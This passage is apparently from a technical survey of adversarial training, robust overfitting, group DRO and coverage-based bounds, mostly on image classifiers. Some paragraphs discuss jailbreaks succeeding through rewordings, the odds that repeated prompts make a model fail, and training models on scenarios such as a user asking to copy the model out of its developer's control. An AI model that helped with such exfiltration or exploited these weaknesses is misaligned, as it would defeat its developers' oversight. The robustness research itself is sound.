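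The result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs in which every number is +1 or −1. A model that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robustness as well. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to the network greatly reduced the data needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On those photographs, the adversarially trained network correctly classified almost all the attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered test images. Much of what it had learned was therefore specific to the training images.

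The extra examples may not need labels. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues prove that about √d unlabelled examples can close the gap in the bell-shaped model, again up to constants. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples labels the rest, mostly correctly, and averaging over all of these removes the noise. So in this model the need for more data is a practical problem, which developers can solve if unlabelled data are easy to collect.

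### The dispute over accuracy

Robustness may also reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues construct a case in which no amount of data prevents this loss. One strong feature, always +1 or −1, has the right sign 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each almost useless alone, whose average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 of them, for example, each could lean towards the right answer by 0.03, with noise of typical size 1. Their average then also leans by 0.03, but with noise of only 0.01. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse this lean but barely affects the strong feature.

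Without an attack, the strong feature disagrees with the average of the weak ones almost only when the strong one is wrong, which is 5% of the time. A classifier that is 99% accurate can get at most a fifth of those inputs wrong, so it must follow the weak features on most of them. Attacked inputs look just like these, so the classifier is right on at most 0.95 × 1/5 = 19% of them. A classifier that follows the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one, while adversarial training gives 95% in both cases.

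This example also counts against the sceptics, because adversarial training replaces fragile cues with a robust one, which is the opposite of learning a shortcut. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that high accuracy often depends on shortcuts that work only in the training environment, so discouraging them often lowers accuracy there. A drop in ordinary accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a fix is narrow.

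Researchers disagree about whether real data resemble this example, in which an attack can make one class look almost exactly like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports measurements showing that the classes in several image datasets are separated. It proves that a robust and perfectly accurate classifier must exist for such data, and concludes that the trade-off is "not inherent". But the robust training methods it examines did much better on training images than on test images, so training may not find such a classifier even though one exists.

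Recent theory also suggests that the trade-off is limited when models are flexible enough. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the best boundary between two classes without an attacker to the best one with an attacker, allowing boundaries of any shape. Under mild conditions, the distance between these boundaries is at most a constant times ε, the size of the change the attacker can make, if the first boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it has corners. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value would therefore reduce the limit to a quarter in the smooth case and a half in the case with corners. They build on Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simple classifiers rather than with accuracy. Their guarantee for finite data is of little practical use because the number of examples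 it requires grows exponentially with d, the number of input values. With ten input values and ε = 0.1, it could require as many as 10³⁰ examples.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a less encouraging result for a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Outside one special case, adversarial training lowers their ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The two results are compatible, since the fixed amount may depend on ε.

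Part of the trade-off may also come from how developers train models. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues identify training images that a model classifies correctly but that an attack capped at a tenth of the usual limit can flip. Weakening the training attacks on these images had almost no effect on robustness and, at a suitable attack strength, improved accuracy on ordinary images. They report a better trade-off than 14 related methods achieve. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still calls the trade-off "hard to handle". It is probably partly avoidable for images, but current methods have not removed it.

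### When adversarial training raises robust error

Adversarial training sometimes worsens results under attack as well as ordinary accuracy, so a developer can't always trade one for the other. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023) found this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*. They made a version of the Waterbirds dataset by cutting water birds and land birds out of photographs and pasting them onto random backgrounds, so the background did not indicate the class, unlike in the bird photographs described earlier. The attacker could darken or brighten the bird, or blur it as if it were moving, but the bird stayed recognisable.

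With only 20 training images, adversarial training against these attacks raised robust error under the same attacks. In one comparison with the lighting attack, Clarysse and colleagues stopped training when robust error on held-out images was lowest, which usually limits overfitting. Robust error still averaged 33.5% after adversarial training, compared with 29.1% after ordinary training.

To explain this, they use the relation

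$$\text{robust error}\;\le\;\text{ordinary error}+\text{susceptibility}$$

where susceptibility is the share of inputs for which an attack can change the model's answer. With 20 images, adversarial training slightly lowered susceptibility but raised ordinary error by more.

The likely reason is that a darkened or blurred bird provides less information about its class. In a set of 20 photographs, a network can also separate the classes by accidental differences, such as a patch of background that appears mostly with one class. The attacks weaken the useful cue and leave the accidental ones intact, so the network depends more on differences that do not recur in new photographs.

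Clarysse and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers with fewer examples than input values, when the attack changes only the one input that determines the class. Suppose there are 50 examples with 1,000 input values each. The useful input puts each example 6 units from the true boundary, and the other inputs are noise of typical size 1. Training on attacks of up to 4 units in effect moves the examples to within 2 units of the boundary, which reduces the weight on the useful input by two thirds relative to that on the noise. Their formula gives a typical robust error of well under 1% after ordinary training and about 18% after adversarial training.

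The effect disappears with more images, presumably because accidental differences no longer separate the classes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), adversarial training began to help against the lighting attack at about 200 images and already helped against blur at 50.

The effect is also absent when the attack makes small changes across the whole image instead of targeting the bird. Against these attacks, adversarial training lowered robust error even with few images, though it raised ordinary error. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training with small changes to handwritten digits even improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, but the benefit faded as they added more.

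The Waterbirds result should concern developers who try to fix rare failures, since they may have only a handful of examples. But after earlier training on a large general collection of images, the networks had only those 20 bird photographs to learn this task from. Adding 20 edge cases to a large set of ordinary examples of the same task is less risky, because the ordinary examples make accidental cues less reliable.

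## The view that exposure helps only as far as its variety reaches

On the third view, added edge cases help to the extent that they cover the inputs a system will later encounter, regardless of how hostile the cases are. Exposure works by bringing more of those inputs into the training distribution, the mixture from which the training data come. Searching for a model's failures is useful because it finds kinds of input that the data lacked. A developer would get the same benefit from finding those inputs by filming ordinary traffic or varying a simulated world.

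### A bound on errors in rare cases

Suppose that a share a of the training inputs are edge cases, and that the model gets a share e of new inputs from the same mixture wrong. The overall error is a weighted average of the error on edge cases and the error on everything else:

$$e = a\,e_{\text{edge}} + (1-a)\,e_{\text{other}}$$

The last term cannot be negative, so

$$e_{\text{edge}} \le \frac{e}{a}$$

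If e is 0.05%, the model makes one mistake in 2,000 inputs. When edge cases make up 0.1% of the mixture, the model could still fail on up to half of them. When they make up 10%, the bound falls to 0.5%. But adding edge cases makes the mixture harder, so this tighter bound holds only once the model's overall error is back down to 0.05%.

A model will often do better than the bound on any particular group, but some group always reaches it. For example, all the inputs the model gets wrong, plus an equal number it gets right, form a group that makes up 0.1% of the mixture and has an error of 50%. This group may have no description a person would recognise, but it shows why rare failures are hard to rule out when nobody knows which group to check.

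Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, devised a training procedure that controls the worst performance over all subpopulations of a given size. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a simpler method, which minimises the average loss on a set share of the training examples, those with the highest loss. This protects groups that were not identified in advance, if the chosen share is close to the smallest group's share of the data. The guarantee in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) weakens as a group's share of the data approaches zero, and the paper conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental.

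The bound does not limit errors on inputs that have no share in training (a = 0). A model could make no errors on the training mixture and still fail on every such input. More elaborate methods can have the same limit. The framework in *DORO* (2021) prepares a model for the worst distribution within some distance of the training distribution, but it considers only distributions whose inputs could have occurred in training.

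### Training for the worst-off group

If developers can name the rare groups, they can train for them directly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It chooses the parameters that minimise the average loss in the group where that average is highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} L(\theta,\,x_i,\,y_i)$$

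where n with the subscript g is the number of training examples in group g. This has the same form as adversarial training, except that the maximum is over groups of examples instead of changes to each example. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each training step by the weight of the example's group.

Sagawa and colleagues tried it on three tasks. The first was to classify birds in the original Waterbirds dataset, where most backgrounds match the type of bird. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, show water birds on land, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy. The second was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men were rare. In the third, a language model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts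 it or does neither. The shortcut there is to treat words like "never" as a sign of contradiction, which they usually are.

At first, group DRO did little for two of the tasks because the networks were large enough to fit nearly every training example, including the rare ones. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, training has almost nothing left to correct in the worst group, even if the network has only memorised that group's examples.

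It worked much better with strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues either penalised large weights, at up to 10,000 times the usual strength, or stopped training early. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the group where accuracy was lowest.

| Task | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
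|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A regularised network cannot fit everything. Ordinary training fits the rare group poorly because errors there add little to the average loss. Group DRO fits that group better, but its average accuracy is up to about 3 points lower than that of ordinary training stopped equally early.

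Much of the gain on images came from showing the rare groups more often. With the best settings for each method, sampling equally from every group raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on birds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on hair colour. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%. These gains are good evidence for the third view, since none of the examples was an attack. On sentence pairs, however, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO raised accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

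Later work found the method harder to use when data are scarce. In the medical scans used in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026), one group had only five training examples. The group weights could concentrate on a single hard group, so the paper adds a penalty that keeps them closer to equal. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that developers rarely know which group each example belongs to, and that a handful of rare examples is too few to choose settings reliably.

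In Delzer and Bender's tests, methods that use explanations of a model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and similar methods. The most consistent method adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the answer, which also widens the data's coverage. Bender helped develop that method. Delzer and Bender also applied group DRO only to models that had already learned the shortcut, so their comparison may understate how well group DRO can work.

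### A bound for inputs from elsewhere

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a bound that can apply even to inputs with no share in training. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution that the model meets later the target, T. For every classifier h in a class H,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

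A classifier's error on the target distribution is at most its error on the source distribution, plus half a measure of how far apart the two distributions are, plus the smallest combined error that any single classifier in the class achieves on both. Exposure has to meet a different requirement for each term.

The source error is the error on new inputs from the training distribution. To keep it low, the model has to learn something general from the added cases instead of memorising them the way the large networks memorised the rare groups.

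Half the distance is the largest difference, for any pair of classifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. Suppose that one classifier relies on the bird and another on the background, and that they disagree on 5% of the source photographs but 50% of the target ones. Half the distance is then at least 0.45, and training on the source does little to favor the right classifier. If the developers replace half the source with photographs like those in the target, the two classifiers disagree on 27.5% of the source, and the difference for this pair falls to 0.225. Hostile inputs that resemble nothing in the target do not reduce the distance and may increase it.

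The last term, λ, depends on whether the labels are correct and consistent. If developers label every role-play prompt, including the novelist's, as one to refuse, but later want the model to help novelists, no classifier can satisfy both the labels and the later goal, and more examples with the same labels will not help.

Ben-David and colleagues also show what happens when training gives some of its weight to target examples. If that weight is α, the target error exceeds the weighted error by at most

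$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)+\lambda\right)$$

Suppose half the distance is 0.4, λ is zero and the weighted error is 0.05%. With a tenth of the weight on edge cases, this bound allows an error of about 36% on them, whereas e/a allows only 0.5%. The simpler bound, e/a, is therefore much tighter once the training data includes edge cases. But if they have no weight, Ben-David and colleagues' bound still limits the error to about 40%, while e/a gives no limit.

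Developers can estimate the distance without knowing the right answers, essentially by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But they need a sample of target inputs, and none exists for attacks that nobody has invented. The estimate also needs an allowance for chance, which grows with the flexibility of the class of classifiers. For linear classifiers with 1,000 input features, the allowance is about 0.68 even with a million examples from each distribution, which is large because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large networks, the bound is useful for showing what exposure has to achieve, but not for predicting error rates.

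### What counts as variety

The third view needs a definition of "covered" that doesn't depend on which inputs the model turns out to handle, or it would be circular. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides one based on the training data alone. Two fragments of an input count as interchangeable if they give the same result in the same surroundings in the training data. An input is covered if a series of swaps between interchangeable fragments turns it into a training example.

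In one study, researchers trained small language models on artificial tasks with 50 possible answers. On inputs outside the training data's coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long the models trained. This was expected, because the answers came from random tables and no learner could have guessed the missing entries. The results inside coverage are more informative. The models quickly learned to handle inputs when many training examples supported the necessary swaps, but improved late when few did. A model can therefore still fail on a rare combination that its training data technically covers.

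Inputs that look varied may also add little. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small models to carry out sequences of text operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, and tested them on sequences absent from training. Models trained only on final answers got roughly 70 to 80% right when every test sequence had the same overall effect as some training sequence. When none did, they got almost everything wrong. A thousand rewordings of one jailbreak may likewise be a narrow training set.

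### Extending the training distribution or going beyond it

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about how much wider coverage can achieve. Hilton (2022), in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, proposes training language models to avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are too likely to be false and that the model could have known to avoid. His rough target is that 99.9% of claims in ordinary use contain no negligent falsehoods, and that 90% of AI researchers cannot get the model to produce one within ten messages. Adversarial training would be one method.

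A commenter on the proposal is not much interested in adversarial training that only adds labelled examples until the training distribution includes the hard cases. If language models roughly interpolate between their training examples, they could answer nearly all of people's questions honestly without learning what to do beyond that range. Developers might then call alignment "98% solved" even though the whole difficulty lies in the remaining cases. The commenter thinks that resisting tricks by today's teenagers would help only marginally in a future with much more advanced technology. Hilton replies that he has a broader aim, which is a model that withstands people actively searching for its failures.

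The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* treats being outside the training set as a matter of degree. If a network has learned to recognise forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies between the training cases, and a six-tined one lies just outside them in one respect. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further outside. The essay recommends adding high-stakes decisions to training, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, so that fewer important cases fall far outside the training set. It says this probably won't solve alignment, and could backfire if what developers teach a capable system about its goals conflicts with the rest of its training.

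The e/a bound depends only on extension. A system will stay sound beyond its training distribution only if rules that agree on the training inputs also agree on later ones, or if something other than the data favours the right rule. Developers can check this only on unfamiliar cases they invent, so the commenter suggests building artificial problems to test it.

### Attackers look for what training left out

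One objection to the third view is that coverage can never be enough, because attackers choose the inputs it missed. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who says that a model may refuse a harmful question and still answer it when it is asked in one of "a million and one" other forms. Carlini compares this to image classifiers, which researchers found easy to attack but very hard to defend.

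The arithmetic supports him. A model that fails on 0.05% of prompts looks very safe to an ordinary user, but someone who tries 2,000 independent prompts from the same mixture has a 63% chance of making it fail at least once. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is over 99%. An attacker who searches intelligently, or uses kinds of prompts absent from training, may need far fewer.

Still, "never" is too strong for a narrow threat model. For example, if an attacker can change each pixel only slightly, adversarial training can search the allowed changes for the worst case. The objection is much stronger for language, because an attacker can replace every word of a request and keep its meaning. Even there, training on the easy attacks makes the remaining ones harder to find, which may be enough when a single failure does limited harm.

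### People learn from few examples

The other objection is that people generalise well from little exposure. Someone who has seen only three- and five-tined forks will recognise one with four, because they understand that tines and a handle make a fork. Defenders of the third view can reply that this person has been looking at objects for years, much as a language model has read a large part of the web before its safety training begins. That is fair, but it makes coverage hard to measure, since almost any earlier experience might count.

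Pruthi and colleagues' experiments are a cleaner test because their small models had no earlier training. In one version, each operation replaced letters according to a random table. Models trained only on final answers got 0% on new sequences of these operations. Models trained on the same range of sequences, but also taught to give the result of every step, got nearly all of them right. So the benefit of exposure also depends on what developers train models to output. Even the models trained on every step got worse as the operations appeared more often in positions that had been rare in training.

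## Does adversarial training of image classifiers hold on new images and new attacks?

Image classifiers are well suited to testing the three views because researchers can define an attack exactly and count failures on thousands of new images. Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of images, and lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they classify correctly under attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

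### What adversarial training has achieved

A network with ordinary training classifies 94.8% of CIFAR-10's unaltered test images correctly, but none of the attacked images in RobustBench's test. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues gets 44.0% of the attacked images right. The network that led RobustBench in April 2026, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), gets 73.7% of them right. It also gets 93.7% of unaltered images right, about a point less than the network with ordinary training, though it is a much larger network.

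Adversarial training usually relies on one attack of about ten steps. The RobustBench leaderboard uses a harder test called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that works without access to the network's internals. The paper behind the leaderboard, *RobustBench*, also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, so that developers do not only tune their defences to AutoAttack. Such attacks have lowered several scores. One entry scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, more than the current leader, but 73.1% under an attack that accounted for the entry's extra component. Another fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. Four published defences near the bottom of the table score below 2%.

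Results are worse on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the highest robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 42.7%, from a network that classifies 75.2% of unaltered images correctly.

### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. After 100 and 150 passes through the training data, they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Robust error on new images dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first reduction, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. The rise amounts to about 820 more failures on the 10,000 test images.

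Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Cap per pixel | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 levels | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4 levels | 62.7% | 85.5% |

When they capped the overall size of the change instead, the rise ranged from 1.2 points on house numbers to 31.8 on ImageNet.

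Robust error starts to rise when the learning rate drops suddenly. Smoother schedules made the rise more gradual but did not remove it, and the lowest error with each of them was higher than with the sudden drop. Network size did not explain the rise either. The largest networks had lower robust error both at their best point and at the end of training, but their error still rose between the two.

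### Why ordinary training suffers less

Networks with ordinary training can fit every training image, including mislabelled ones, and still improve on new images. Rice and colleagues say that neither classical statistics nor newer theory fully explains why adversarial training differs.

One plausible reason is that adversarial training has to fit much more than the images themselves. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a cat as a dog. An ordinary network can memorise this as an isolated exception, and the answer "dog" may cover only a tiny region around the photograph, which new cat pictures almost never fall into. Adversarial training requires the answer "dog" for every allowed change to the photograph, so the exception covers a much larger region. Testing under attack also makes errors more likely, because a new cat picture only has to be close enough to that region for an allowed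 change to move it inside.

More and colleagues prove a result that might look like an explanation. They measure loss by squared error and show that

$$\text{gap}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\right)^2$$

where the gap is the robust loss on new data minus the robust loss on the training data, σ² is the part of the answers that no model can predict, R is the loss on unaltered training data, L limits how steeply the model's output can change, and ρ is the size of the attack. If σ² is 0.25, R is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. But with ρ = 0, which is ordinary training, the bound is 0.24. It reflects the fact that a model can memorise noise in old data and cannot predict it in new data. It does not imply that robust error should rise as training continues, or that adversarial training should suffer more.

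### Causes and remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch when it did best on images held out from training. This improved robustness as much as several years of more elaborate methods had. Researchers saw TRADES, a method that balances accuracy against robustness, as a substantial advance, with a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain adversarial training by choosing the best epoch, using the same kind of network and the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

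They then compared early stopping with other remedies on a smaller network.

| Remedy | Robust error of the final network | Lowest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping, with 1,000 held-out images | 46.9% | 46.7% |
| Penalty on the sizes of the weights | 53.0% | 48.6% |
| Penalty on the squares of the weights | 55.2% | 46.4% |
| Masking out a random square of each image | 48.8% | 46.7% |
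| Blending pairs of images and their labels | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| 500,000 extra photographs without labels | 47.1% | 40.2% |

Strong weight penalties made group DRO work, but here they could not replace early stopping. Only the extra photographs, which were labeled by an ordinary classifier, clearly lowered the best error, by about 6.5 points. Robust error still varied widely from one epoch to the next, so the gain depended on picking a good epoch.

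If memorised labels are the cause, softening the labels should help. Self-adaptive training does this by mixing each label with the network's earlier predictions. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is 53.3%, only slightly above the 53.1% for TRADES on a network of the same design. Blending pairs of images also softens labels, but it did slightly worse than early stopping.

Another explanation is that training may settle on weights where the loss is low but rises sharply if any of them change slightly. Such a solution, called a sharp minimum, depends on the exact training set and may fail on new data. Adversarial weight perturbation counters this by disturbing the weights as well as the images during training. It scores 56.2% on RobustBench, about 3 points more than the entry by Rice and colleagues, which uses a larger network. Among entries trained with extra photographs, though, it leads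 a comparable method by only half a point (60.0% to 59.5%). More and colleagues also cite work on smoothing the network during training and on changing how training treats the adversarial examples that cause the overfitting.

A third explanation is that the network relies on accidental cues in the natural images, as in the experiment with 20 bird photographs. If so, more images should help, and adding them has produced by far the largest gains. For one large network design, RobustBench lists 57.1% accuracy on attacked images without extra data and 65.9% with it, both from the same research team. Later entries with the same design added synthetic images from generators, which are models trained to produce new pictures like those in CIFAR-10. They reached 66.1% with 100 million synthetic images and 70.7% with 50 million from a better generator. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 85.3%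 without extra data to 93.3% for the best of these entries, so at least part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy came from a lack of data.

These comparisons are rough because the entries differ in other training details. The success of extra data also doesn't show why it helps. One possible reason is that more correctly labelled images limit the damage from mislabelled ones, such as a cat labelled as a dog.

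### When overfitting is harmless in theory

Fitting the training data perfectly does not always hurt robustness. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove this for a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each patch counts. In their model data, one patch carries a signal of strength m that reveals the class, and the other patches contain random noise of size σ. An attacker can change each patch by a total of τ. With enough training images and a strong enough signal, the network drives its robust training loss close to zero, and its robust error on new images is still at most

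$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(m-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where C is a constant. The attack in effect subtracts τ from the signal. Suppose that Cm²/σ² is 12. The bound is then about 6 in a million without an attack, but 5% when τ is half of m.

The attack size τ also changes what the network learns. When τ is small compared with m, training proceeds much as it would without attacks. At moderate sizes, the attack cancels what attention would learn, so the transformer weights every patch about equally and behaves like a linear classifier. It can still be robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples. Once τ approaches m, the guarantee no longer holds.

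Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet agree with the theory. But the proof assumes that the number of values in each patch exceeds roughly the square of the number of training images, which is far from true of real image sets. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, each patch would need about 2.5 billion values, whereas a whole image has 3,072. The proof also assumes that every label is correct, so it cannot show that memorising wrong labels is harmless. Zhang and colleagues cite other theoretical work in which fitting noisy data makes simple models more vulnerable to attack.

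### New classes

Vision-language models allow a harder test than new photographs of familiar objects, because they can sort images into classes that were absent from the robustness training. CLIP, for example, compares a picture with short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match, so a user can add a class by typing its name. In adversarial prompt tuning, developers leave the network unchanged and train only a few numbers that replace the words around the class name.

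Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, trained CLIP in this way on some of the classes in a set of object photographs, with a cap of 4 brightness levels. Throughout training, robust loss on new images stayed stable for those classes, but for the other classes it rose, and its gap from the loss on unaltered images widened. Early stopping based on the training classes would have missed this problem.

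Chen and colleagues think that the model learns shortcuts, partly by recognising the patterns that the attack leaves in images of the training classes. They illustrate this with invented data with two features. In training, birds are centred at (1.5, 3.0) and other things at (−1.5, −3.0). The second feature separates the classes more widely, so a classifier might give it twice the weight of the first. In the test classes only the second feature reverses, so a bird is at (1.5, −3.0). Its score is 1.5 − 2 × 3.0 = −4.5, which is on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that used only the first feature would classify the bird correctly.

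Because the reversal guarantees failure, this example illustrates the shortcut explanation but doesn't test it. A remedy based on the explanation provides better evidence. Chen and colleagues train several decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts, and train the prompt they intend to use to differ from the decoys. In tests covering 15 datasets, they report greater robustness on new classes than earlier methods achieved.

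### Other kinds of attack

The cap on each pixel excludes many changes that people hardly notice. For example, warping a picture slightly can move the edge of a dark object by one pixel, which may change the pixels along that edge by 100 levels or more. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks on only one kind of attack, then tested them on twelve. The table shows robust accuracy for some of these attacks.

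| Test condition | Trained with a cap on the overall change | Trained with a cap on each pixel |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| Cap on the overall change | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| Cap on each pixel, 8 levels | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| Shifted colours | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Artificial snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| Slight warping | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Worst of all twelve attacks for each image | 0.1% | 1.3% |

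Robustness carried over well between some attacks but hardly at all to warping. The network trained with a cap on the change to each pixel averaged 48.7% over the twelve attacks, although some of them may be mild. For security, the relevant figure is the worst case, in which an attacker picks the most effective attack for each image. That attacker would fool the network on nearly 99% of images.

The narrow-fix view predicts this pattern, but another result in the same experiments counts against it. Dai and colleagues again trained a network on attacks with a cap on overall change, but added a penalty whenever the attack moved the network's class scores. Accuracy rose from 2.1% to 48.2% under warping, although the network had never trained on a warped image, and from 44.9% to 65.5% under colour shifts. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 1.7 points. The gain depends heavily on the penalty's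 strength. At half that strength, accuracy under warping reached only 17.4%.

Even a penalty based on random noise helped. For the network trained with a cap on the change to each pixel, it raised accuracy under warping from 6.3% to 42.3%, but lowered accuracy by 10 points against the attack used in training and by 7 points on unaltered images. Noise was almost useless in the 2014 digit experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used it instead of adversarial training. Here the noise penalty was added to adversarial training, and it directly discouraged the network from changing its scores.

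### Larger changes

Robust accuracy also falls quickly as the cap grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports results for adversarial training with ten-step attacks on a small network. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 47.0% at 8 levels, 33.3% at 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32. The last figure is barely above the 10% that always naming the same class would score. If each network was trained at the same cap it was tested on, one trained only at 8 levels would probably do even worse at the larger caps.

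Some of this decline is unavoidable, because large changes can hide or replace the object.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can decline to answer and leave the image to a person when its confidence, the probability it gives its top answer, is below a threshold. A threshold alone catches few attacks, since ordinary networks are often highly confident about adversarial examples.

Training can change that. Adversarial training normally teaches the network to give the correct answer with full confidence however the attack has altered the image. Developers can instead lower the target confidence as the change grows, until it reaches 10% for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes at the cap. If the network's confidence also drops on larger or unfamiliar changes, it will decline those images. Declining an image is easier than classifying it correctly, so one might expect this to carry over better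 to new attacks.

An adaptive attacker will respond by searching for images that the network gets wrong with high confidence. A fair test also has to count the legitimate images that the classifier declines, because one that declined every image would never give a wrong answer. There can be a great many of these, as with the filter in RAILS. Declining is also more practical in a hospital, which can send an uncertain scan to a radiologist, than in a car at a junction, which still has to act.

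### Adding new attacks later

Developers can also wait for a new attack to appear and then train on it, which Dai and colleagues call continual robust training. In their main experiment, they first trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attack that limits the total change to an image. They then introduced three more attacks one at a time, training the network for ten more epochs after each. The first warped the image, the second limited the change to each pixel, and the third shifted the colours.

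When the further training used only the newest attack, each new defence weakened earlier ones. The defences all shared the same parameters, unlike immune memories of different infections. Training on warping raised accuracy under warping from 2.1% to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under the original attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. The next round, on an attack that limits the change to each pixel, cut accuracy under warping to 11.2%, and the round on colour shifts cut it to 3.9%. After that round, an attacker who could choose among all four attacks would have succeeded on 97.5% of the images.

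Training on old attacks alongside the new one largely prevented this. Dai and colleagues drew one known attack for each batch of images, favouring attacks that the network currently handled worst. Final accuracy under the worst of the four attacks was 29.4%. Adding the penalty on changes in the class scores raised it to 34.9%.

The penalty comes from a theorem about two attacks. If L₁ and L₂ are a network's average losses under them, then with high probability

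$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;M\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a_i+b_i\bigr)+D$$

where aᵢ is the furthest that the first attack can move the class scores for image i, bᵢ is the same for the second attack, M is how fast the loss can change with the scores, and D is an allowance for chance that shrinks as the number of images n grows. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network cannot do much worse under one than under the other. The penalty reduces only the distances for known attacks, however. For an attack that nobody has invented, one of the two distances remains uncontrolled, so the theorem gives a reason to try the penalty but no guarantee against new attacks.

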